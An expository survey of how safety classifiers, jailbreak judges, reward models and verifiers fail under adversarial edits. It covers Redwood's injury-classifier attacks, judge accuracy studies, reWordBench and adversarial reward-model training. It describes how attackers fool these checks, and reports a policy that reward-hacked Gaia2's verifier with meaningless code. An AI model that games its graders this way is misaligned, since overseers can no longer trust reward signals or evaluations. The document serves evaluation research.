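When Ziegler and colleagues were collecting attacks to train on, an attacker could submit a text once the classifier scored it below 0.05. The final tests used thresholds of about 0.002, the strictest at which readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. At that setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This does little harm in a story, which can continue harmlessly in many ways. A verifier that rejected a quarter of correct answers would do more harm, especially on hard questions that a policy rarely answers correctly.

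### Three rounds of adversarial training

In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries while watching the classifier's score. In the second, GPT-3 reworded these passages, and Ziegler and colleagues kept the versions that the classifier passed. In the third, contractors used software that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

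The second round was a paraphrase attack. People found an injury in 21% of the rewordings used for training, so without human labels, nearly four in five of the apparent successes would have been wrongly counted as real.

The training made no visible difference on ordinary data. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a test set of 100,033. With so few misses, the true miss rate of either classifier could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement might not have shown up in this test.

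The attackers did notice a difference. These are the average minutes that contractors needed per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

In a larger comparison using the software, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was. The time per success also doubled in this comparison.

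### What attacker time measures

Ziegler and colleagues measured how hard each classifier was to attack by dividing the total time that contractors spent attacking it by the number of successes. An error rate could not have distinguished the classifiers, because the software only let contractors submit texts that the classifier passed, so every classifier had an accuracy of zero on the attacks made against it. The average time per success can show a partial improvement that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

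To see what the price means, suppose successes arrive at a steady rate, with an average of T minutes between them. The chance that an attacker finds at least one within t minutes is then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

With the software, training halves the rate at which attackers succeed, from once every 13 minutes to once every 26. An attacker's chance of succeeding within five minutes falls from 32% to 17%, but the chance of succeeding within an hour falls only from 99% to 90%.

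The failure rate on ordinary data is also a poor guide to how quickly an attacker can find a failure. Roughly 3 of every 100,000 continuations that the original filter passed contained an injury. Someone reading these at one every ten seconds would need about 93 hours, on average, to find a failure, while a contractor with the software needed 13 minutes.

Finding a new failure takes human labour, but an attacker who already has one can submit it again with no further work. The amount of labour is also a poor guide to how easily a policy in training could find failures, because the policy can submit thousands of answers while a contractor edits one passage.

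The doubling may not reflect much general robustness either. Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a reassessment in September 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. Contractors tended to find a simple tactic and repeat it, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the software. A new attacker with different habits might therefore find the trained classifier almost as easy to fool as the original.

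### Borderline injuries and a plain death

Most of the contractors' successes described injuries indirectly. In a typical example, a character's casual remark implies that the person she is talking to cut someone's throat the day before. After about an hour with the same software, a researcher found a much worse failure, a continuation that explicitly described a character dying on the spot and then ended in irrelevant words. Redwood Research reported a similar example that took around 40 minutes to find. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, well below the threshold.

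The researcher was slower than the average contractor, who needed 26 minutes, but was looking for a different kind of failure. Reports of time per success should therefore include who was attacking and how serious a failure had to be to count. The instructions also matter, because Redwood Research had told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely recognizable.

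A mistake in the final tests made this problem worse. After a misunderstanding with the company that supplied labelers, the "unsure" option was missing, and people answered "yes" to many borderline texts. Counting only clear injuries would have lengthened all the times contractors took to find failures, perhaps most for the final classifier, because its attackers relied more on borderline cases. The training could therefore have made clear failures more than twice as hard for these contractors to find, even if it did little against other people.

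The project aimed to build a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. Redwood Research concluded that the project had fallen well short of this and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. It did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. The classifier was small even for 2022, and in a follow-up check it failed to learn most of the adversarial examples in its training data.

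### Four judges compared with human labels

Ziegler and colleagues were able to have people label every text that mattered. Researchers who test jailbreaks usually can't, because one attack may produce thousands of outputs for each harmful request, so they have another model label the outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the labels from four such judges with people's labels.

The study used 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and four language models of different sizes. It compared five ways of getting the models to comply, from sending the request unchanged to automated searches for wording that works. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and outputs rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the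 hired labelers' tasks and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

For the main comparison, the study selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Moving the threshold hardly helped. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

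Judge accuracy depended on both the attack and the model that wrote the output. When requests were unchanged, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Other attacks produced a different pattern, so a tester can't measure a judge on one model and apply a fixed correction to the others.

The choice of outputs may explain why these results differ from those in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), where the same HarmBench classifier agreed with the majority of three human labelers on 90.1% of 596 outputs. Those outputs came from the set that the classifier's developers had built to validate it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals that are easy to classify.

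Suppose a judge correctly labels all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 outputs, but only 55% of the remaining 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, so both studies can be right. But the remaining 100 outputs determine whether an attack worked.

Human labellers found only 1,437 (22%) of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful. (The paper prints 78%, but its own counts show that it swapped the two percentages.) Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT cleared, so we can't tell from the study how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

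### A Chinese benchmark without the filter

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other judges on about 35,000 answers to disguised harmful requests in Chinese and kept the easy cases. About 80% of the answers were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would be about 80% accurate. Averaging a judge's accuracy on harmful answers with its accuracy on harmless ones removes this advantage and gives a figure closer to those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

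| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Accuracy | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% | 75.5% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% | 83.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% | 67.5% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 60.0% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 60.0% |
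| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 37.3% |

Qwen3Guard can also call an answer disputed, which the table counts as harmless. Six of the seven judges did better than chance, though only YuFeng-XGuard flagged more than half of the harmful answers. Stronger AI models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked only samples. If those models make the same mistakes as the judges, the table makes the judges look better than they are.

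### Whether optimized attacks cause more harm

Most automated attacks improve a prompt over many steps. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, although one would expect them to rise. The judges' scores didn't consistently rise either, and the outputs became no easier to judge.

The ratings cover only flagged outputs. Suppose an attack gets 10 flagged outputs from 1,000 attempts at first and 200 later, and half of the flagged outputs are harmful each time. The rated harm per flagged output stays flat, but the number of harmful outputs rises from 5 to 100. The paper similarly suggests that attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and don't make its answers more harmful. So the result doesn't show that optimization is useless. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), human labels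 reduced the measured success of an optimized attack, but it still clearly beat the version without optimization.

### How a judge's errors become attack successes

Let α be the true share of attacks that produce harmful output. Let h be the share of harmful outputs that a judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the success rate that a tester should expect to measure as

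$$\text{measured success} = h\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

If an attack never works, α is zero and the measured success is f. Every reported success is then the judge's error.

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable and a judge is equally accurate on both, but the measured success rates differ by 14 percentage points. The values of h and f below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
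|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful outputs flagged (h) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless outputs flagged (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

False alarms matter much more when an attack makes repeated attempts, because many studies count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Repeated attempts also help someone who keeps submitting wrong answers to a judge. An attack guided by the judge's verdicts may need fewer attempts to get a false alarm, because the verdicts help show what triggers one. Searches for a classifier's errors collected images it mislabelled in much the same way.

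*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that people also find harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the correction. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful, the chance that an attack worked is 22% with one flagged output and about 92% with ten. The 92% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and the chance would be little higher than 22% if all ten outputs exploited the same flaw in the judge.

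Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harm that a judge misses. In the example above, it would give 38% for System A and 45% for System B, although the true rate for both is 50%. Rearranging the formula corrects both kinds of error:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured success} - f}{h - f}$$

To use this, a tester needs values of h and f for the particular system and attack, and those have to come from human labels. If h and f are nearly equal, as they are for a judge close to chance, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either value make the estimate useless.

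### Judges that miss successful attacks

An untested judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 outputs to eight AI graders, and the share they labelled as full compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small graders tended to label compliant answers as evasive, especially answers presented as fiction or history. On a second set of 900, one of these three found no compliant answers, while a stronger grader found 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the outputs, because most were clear refusals. Human labels on a sample of the second set suggested a compliance rate of 28%, about twice the stronger grader's figure for the same sample.

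Gao added harmless text around harmful outputs that a judge had correctly flagged. For three small chat models acting as judges, at least one addition reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of these outputs. HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict for only 3.4%, but it missed 21 of 30 harmful outputs when Gao used its weights to search for additions. Two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and, after discussing five disagreements, concluded that the harmful content was still there in every case.

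Testing a judge on the kind of outputs it will label makes its mistakes easier to allow for. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated evaluator with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts and found that it flagged 2.3% of harmless outputs and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. At that rate, 100 independent harmless outputs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the researchers counted a jailbreak as successful only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a category, so a few isolated false alarms couldn't make it count as a success.

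## Reward models on reworded answers and on answers whose meaning was changed

Gao's harmless additions made judges reverse their verdicts on outputs that were still harmful. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and keep its verdict after someone has edited a right answer into a wrong one. Jia and Liang's names for these errors, oversensitivity and overstability, fit any judge V that gives one of two verdicts. With c as the correct verdict and a′ as an edited version of an answer a to the question q, they are

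$$\text{oversensitivity: } V(q,a')\neq V(q,a) \text{ although } c(q,a')=c(q,a)$$

$$\text{overstability: } V(q,a')=V(q,a) \text{ although } c(q,a')\neq c(q,a)$$

Either pattern proves that the judge is wrong about exactly one of the two answers. To detect this, a tester only needs to know whether the edit changed the correct verdict, which is often much easier to decide than whether a long answer is right. But a judge can avoid both patterns and still be wrong about both answers, so these tests can't replace measuring accuracy.

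### reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models for oversensitivity. They started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They altered the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They then measured how far accuracy fell, where accuracy is the share of prompts for which a model ranks the better answer higher.

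Some of the alterations use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around a text. Others imitate the noise of everyday writing, with typos, paraphrases by a language model, or errors from repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest target programs, mathematics, or requests that a model should refuse.

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Wu and colleagues mainly compare how the model ranks answers before and after an alteration, rather than the scores themselves, because few alterations leave an answer exactly as good as before. For example, putting an answer inside ten pairs of quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could fairly mark it down for style. If both answers get the quotation marks, both should lose about as much, and the better one should still rank higher.

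The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten models for six of the alterations.

| Alteration | Before | After | Models below 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 71–95% | 74–95% | 0 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 75–92% | 66–90% | 0 |
| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 55–98% | 53–95% | 0 |
| Code: comments call both programs bad | 70–99% | 60–99% | 0 |
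| Code: comments call the right program bad and the wrong one good | 70–99% | 10–63% | 8 |
| Code: each program followed by the other | 70–99% | 13–81% | 7 |

The last two changes lowered the models' scores the most, although neither affects what a program does. The pasted code comes after the return statement, so it never runs. When the comments criticized both programs, nine of the ten models lost at most seven points. The models therefore failed mainly because they treated the difference between the comments as evidence about the code. A policy could exploit the same weakness by praising its own work.

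RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the right solution always has its final answer in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading. A reward model could therefore score 100% using only the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on average across ten models. The largest fall, which they highlight, was from above 95% to 73%, while one model rose from 94% to 95%.

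A drop in accuracy also understates how many rankings changed. If, out of 100 rankings, an alteration turns 15 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 10 points even though 20 rankings changed. One model's accuracy rose from 75% to 81% when both answers contained typos, so the typos must have reversed some of its rankings.

Rankings also don't show every change that matters in training. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations hardly affected accuracy but changed the raw scores a lot. A policy learns from differences in score between its own answers, so it could learn a formatting habit that raises the score even if that habit never reversed a ranking in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also used the same alterations for every model, and they expect that an attacker who tailored them to one model would do more damage.

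Language-model judges are also harder to measure because they sometimes give different verdicts on the same input. *JudgeSense* (2026), which reworded the instructions to judges instead of the answers, warns against subtracting this noise from the rate at which verdicts change after rewording. A judge that decides by coin flip changes its verdict half of the time, whether or not the instructions are reworded, so the subtraction gives zero and the judge looks perfectly stable.

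### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then tried to reduce oversensitivity in training. Their training data had human scores s for answers y to prompts x, and a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ of each answer. The reward model R learned by minimizing the average of

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, the gap between the model's score for an answer and the score people gave it. The second penalizes any difference between the model's scores for the answer and its paraphrase, and Wu and colleagues set its weight α to 10. Suppose people gave an answer a 4. If the model gives the answer a 4 and its paraphrase a 3, the first term is zero and the second is 10. If the model gives both a 3, the first term is 1 and the second is zero. The penalty therefore makes consistency much more important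 than matching the human score.

They compared this model with a standard one trained without paraphrases. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench before the arrow and on the altered versions after it.

| Category | Standard | With the penalty | Change, clean | Change, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | −3.1 | +4.3 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | −4.2 | +3.6 |
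| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | −1.7 | +3.2 |

On reasoning, the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs shrank from 20.7 to 15.8 points. Of that 4.9-point reduction, 3.2 points came from higher accuracy on altered inputs and 1.7 from lower accuracy on clean ones. On safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though the model got worse on both clean and altered inputs. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of progress by itself, and a model that gave every answer the same score would have no drop.

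Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the altered inputs is the better measure of a model's quality, because a model can score well on the originals through shortcuts such as the boxed answers. If they are right, some of the accuracy that models lose on the altered inputs came from shortcuts. But RewardBench's shortcuts can explain all of the losses only if every category has one, and the boxed answers affect only mathematics.

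The training also helped with alterations very unlike paraphrases. In the harder chat category, the average drop from these other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. A simpler method, which added the paraphrases to the training data with the original scores, helped less in every category.

The penalty also improved the answers that the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. In direct comparisons, the penalized model's choices beat the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so human verdicts would be stronger evidence.

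### Word substitution and whether the meaning survived

The penalty assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same score as the original. Wu and colleagues checked this assumption only on a small scale, and some of their other rewordings clearly introduce mistakes. In one example, converting a text to speech and back turned "sharks" into "sharps". Earlier research on word-swapping attacks shows how misleading unchecked rewordings can be.

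These attacks replace words in a text with near-synonyms, one after another, until a classifier changes its output. Two such programs, GeneticAttack (2018) and TextFooler (2019), choose replacements whose embeddings are close to those of the original words. Their developers reported high success rates and presented the altered texts as keeping the original meaning.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved a text's meaning. They proposed requiring an average of at least 4, or "agree". Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" with "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive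 to negative, and a reader might well agree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning was unchanged, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because they asked people whether two texts were similar. People may call two sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when those words reverse the meaning.

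Later checks mostly gave similar results. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to deny that the new word kept the meaning. This was true for every attack in the study, whether or not people saw the surrounding text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated how well the meaning was kept at 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

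*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a more favourable result for its own attack, with labelers classifying altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. This is compatible with the less favourable findings, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably negative. Human participants in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) also found many genuine attacks, substitutions that fooled a classifier and preserved the meaning, although the results were no more natural than those of the best programs.

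Replacing one year or chemical element with another usually doesn't change the sentiment of a film review, but it can make a factual answer false. If a training set includes such replacements as paraphrases, penalizing the reward model for scoring them differently from the originals will teach it to ignore the details it should check.

### Digits that change class inside the ball

Something similar happens when developers train image classifiers to withstand changes within a norm ball that is too large. Tramèr and colleagues call an image that exploits this weakness an invariance adversarial example. Their attack on handwritten digits doesn't need access to any classifier. Given an 8, the program slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits and finds the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then copies groups of differing pixels from the 3 into the 8, using as few as it can.

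Forty people labelled the results. In the version that limited the number of changed pixels, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images. The successful attacks changed a median of 25 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared several classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of them. Three defences designed to withstand changes to a few pixels, or large changes of other sorts, agreed on only 38%, 47% and 58%. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained networks that differed only in the size of the ball used in training. Networks trained with larger balls withstood ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often about digits that had really changed. Even networks trained with small balls agreed with people less often than the undefended one did.

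Ordinary test images don't reveal this problem, because they are clean, centred digits with few cases in between. Among such images, even the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Small changes to every pixel hardly affect that number, so training for a large ball favours such clues over the strokes that make a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained for large balls still did worse than the undefended network.

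Reducing one of the two errors need not increase the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a linear classifier, which computes several weighted sums of its inputs. The largest singular value of its weights limits how much a small change to the input can change the sums. Other properties of the weights determine which large changes leave the sums almost untouched, and a designer can set these independently. The two errors start to conflict when the tester's rule for what should not matter includes something that does.

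Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change because otherwise anyone could replace an 8 with an ordinary 3 that the classifier labels an 8, which would be just another misclassified image. Similarly, any wrong answer that a judge accepts is an error, but if it differs from a right answer in only one detail, the tester also learns which detail the judge missed.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

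A contrast set pairs test inputs with slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct label. The test becomes much stricter if a judge gets credit only for pairs in which it judges both answers correctly. When each pair has one right and one wrong answer, a judge that accepts everything is correct on half of the answers but gets no credit for any pair.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to seven language-model judges asked to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the style or layout, and others, according to human annotators, changed the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues used different model families to write, check and judge the edits, so that no model would be tested on its own work.

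When a judge's score for an answer is near the cut-off, almost any edit can change the verdict, so comparing judges at their default settings would be unfair. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off that kept its verdict the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the verdict then changed after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The two rates would have been equal if the judges had changed their verdicts at random, so the judges did respond to meaning, but they missed about two thirds of the changes to it.

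All seven judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more forceful, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. For example, if a paper finds that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin, the first kind of edit extends the claim to all basins, and the second drops "may" and adds "substantially". A policy trained against such a judge might therefore sound more certain than its evidence allows without being penalized.

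These two rates need to be reported with accuracy, because a judge whose verdict changes when the correct verdict changes may have been right both times or wrong both times. For example, it may have rejected a careful claim and then accepted an exaggerated one. Chen and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, earlier evaluations never measured how judges respond to changes in meaning. But *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), published a few months before their paper, combines paraphrases and format changes with rewrites that turn a good answer into a bad one on the same topic.

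Another test keeps the answer fixed and changes the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 health conversations, so that answers that had met it should now fail, and vice versa. The judge's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a LLaMA model. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only informally. If some criteria were not properly reversed, the judge did better than these figures suggest.

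### Errors inserted into correct proofs

Proofs are a harder test because one false step can undermine everything that follows. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They picked a target grade from 0 to 7 at random and inserted errors, such as using a lemma without justification, that should lower the solution to that grade. The marking schemes came from MathArena, a project that tests language models on competition problems. Human experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

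To compare a model's grades with theirs, Ospanov and colleagues used the quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of solutions that get grade i from the experts and grade j from the model, and E is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference, a grade that is four points off counts 16 times as much as one that is one point off.

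The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 language models in this comparison reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without these, the best result was 0.53. Stronger models released since then may do better.

When given the correct solution and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. These averages suggest that several models overlook inserted mistakes, but a lenient grader would also give too many points. Measuring how much a model reacted to the error requires comparing its grade with the grade for the unaltered solution.

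Taking the most common of 16 grades hardly reduced the overgrading. A more effective method has the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair these grades are, rating the promising ones more often. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's average overgrading from 1.4 points to 0.3 and raised its agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, so it can't be used for theorems that nobody has proved yet.

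Inserted errors may not resemble the errors that models make on their own. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested an automatic grader, ProofGrader, on solutions written by language models. ProofGrader's score was more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%, so it was not especially lenient overall. But when a proof depended on a false general claim, ProofGrader often treated the problem as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the whole argument failed. It also made the most grading errors on solutions by OpenAI's o3, the model it was built on, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models more readily accept mistakes made by models in their own family.

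Developers can also train models on inserted errors. In *StructReward* (2026), a strong language model rewrote one step of a correct solution, and the model being trained learned to find the changed step and pick the correct version. A program discarded pairs in which more than one step had changed, but it couldn't check whether the new step was wrong, so some pairs may contain two correct solutions.

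Ospanov and colleagues trained two models on synthetic solutions with inserted errors. When the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had the correct solution, training reduced its average overgrading from 3.2 points to 0.3 and raised agreement from 0.02 to 0.35. Without it, agreement hardly changed, from 0.06 to 0.07, because the model had learned to give lower grades but was no better at telling which proofs deserved them.

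### Training against both errors

A reward model trained only to ignore paraphrases can also start to ignore changes in meaning, and training only on inserted errors can make it too sensitive to harmless changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome that combines the two kinds of training. Crome divides an answer's features into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones, such as length and layout, which only tend to accompany good answers in the training data.

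A language model lists the causal features that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Training the reward model to prefer the better version teaches it to be sensitive to these features. For the question about the Berlin Wall, the worse version might give the wrong year but keep the rest of the paragraph.

Srivastava and colleagues teach a reward model stability by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. For example, two answers about the Berlin Wall are equally useless for a question about photosynthesis, even if one is much longer or better organized. A reward model that scores answers higher for length or layout won't match the tie label. This method avoids a weakness of paraphrases, which they warn may accidentally change an answer's content.

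With Δ as the difference between the scores of two answers, and σ as the function that turns this difference into a probability of preferring the first, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{better, worse}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers. The first term falls as the better answer's score rises further above the other's, and the second is smallest when tied answers have equal scores. With λ at 1, as in the experiments, a tied pair contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.55 if they differ by 3.

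Wu and colleagues had not yet released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues re-created 23 of its alterations. They compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. The average accuracies below are from one set of experiments, in which the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the altered answers.

| Training | RewardBench | Altered inputs | Difference in points |
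|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Unlike Wu and colleagues' penalty, Crome also raised accuracy on unaltered inputs. But its accuracy fell by almost the same amount as RRM's when inputs were altered, so nearly all of its advantage over RRM came from being more accurate overall. Crome was less accurate than RRM on the harder chat questions, at 68.8% against 72.0%.

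In a separate comparison of several kinds of ties, training with any of them beat training with only the better and worse rewrites. This supports training against both errors, although neither benchmark separately measures how well a reward model notices a single changed fact.

Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, since these are the most useful for training. This filter could cause a problem because it also favours pairs with a wrong label. If the language model tried to make an answer worse but accidentally improved it, a good reward model will score the changed answer higher, contrary to the label, and the filter will keep the pair.

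### Gaia2's verifier

In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier with both kinds of edit and also used it to train a policy. Gaia2 is a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as rescheduling a meeting after a friend replies. Its verifier checks only the actions that change something, such as sending a message, and does not check how the agent gathers information. It compares those actions with the shortest sequence of such actions that solves the task, which a person wrote beforehand.

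Some details have to match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model decides whether the agent's wording of a message is equivalent. The verifier also checks that the agent took each action after the actions it depends on. If the task sets a time for an action, the verifier checks that the agent took it close enough to that time.

Froger and colleagues built their first tests from the correct sequences. They made some changes that keep a sequence valid and others that make it invalid, then checked that the verifier accepted the valid sequences and rejected the invalid ones. For example, the agent may send two independent messages in either order, but it can't forward a password before receiving it. These tests are quick to run after every change to the verifier, but Froger and colleagues point out that they catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that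 the edited sequences may not look like anything a real agent would do.

They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successful. A language model that saw all of the actions and criteria at once agreed with only 72% of the labels, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were successful. These figures imply that the verifier accepted under 1% of failed attempts, while the language model accepted about a third.

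These attempts came from agents that had not trained against the verifier. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool it. In search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, so the reward depended heavily on the language model that compares messages. The policy filled its final message with increasingly complicated code that contained no real answer, and the language model accepted it.

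Editing correct messages would probably not have revealed this flaw. A paraphrase still contains the right answer, and a version with a wrong name or number still looks like an ordinary message. The policy's message was neither of these, and it emerged only because training kept rewarding whatever the language model accepted. In later experiments, Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on message style that was the same for every task.

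## A language model trained to find bad answers that a reward model scores highly

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to write bad answers that a chosen reward model scores highly, then uses these answers to train a more robust reward model. Adv-RM looks for exploits deliberately, whereas the policy that fooled Gaia2's verifier found its exploit as a side effect of training for something else. The attack is generative because the attacker starts from the question and can write anything.

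### What counts as fooling a reward model

A reward model doesn't accept or reject answers, and adding ten points to all its scores would leave every ranking the same. Bukharin and colleagues therefore define success for a pair of answers, a₁ and a₂, to the same question. The attack succeeds if

$$R_{\text{target}}(a_1) > R_{\text{target}}(a_2) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(a_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(a_2)$$

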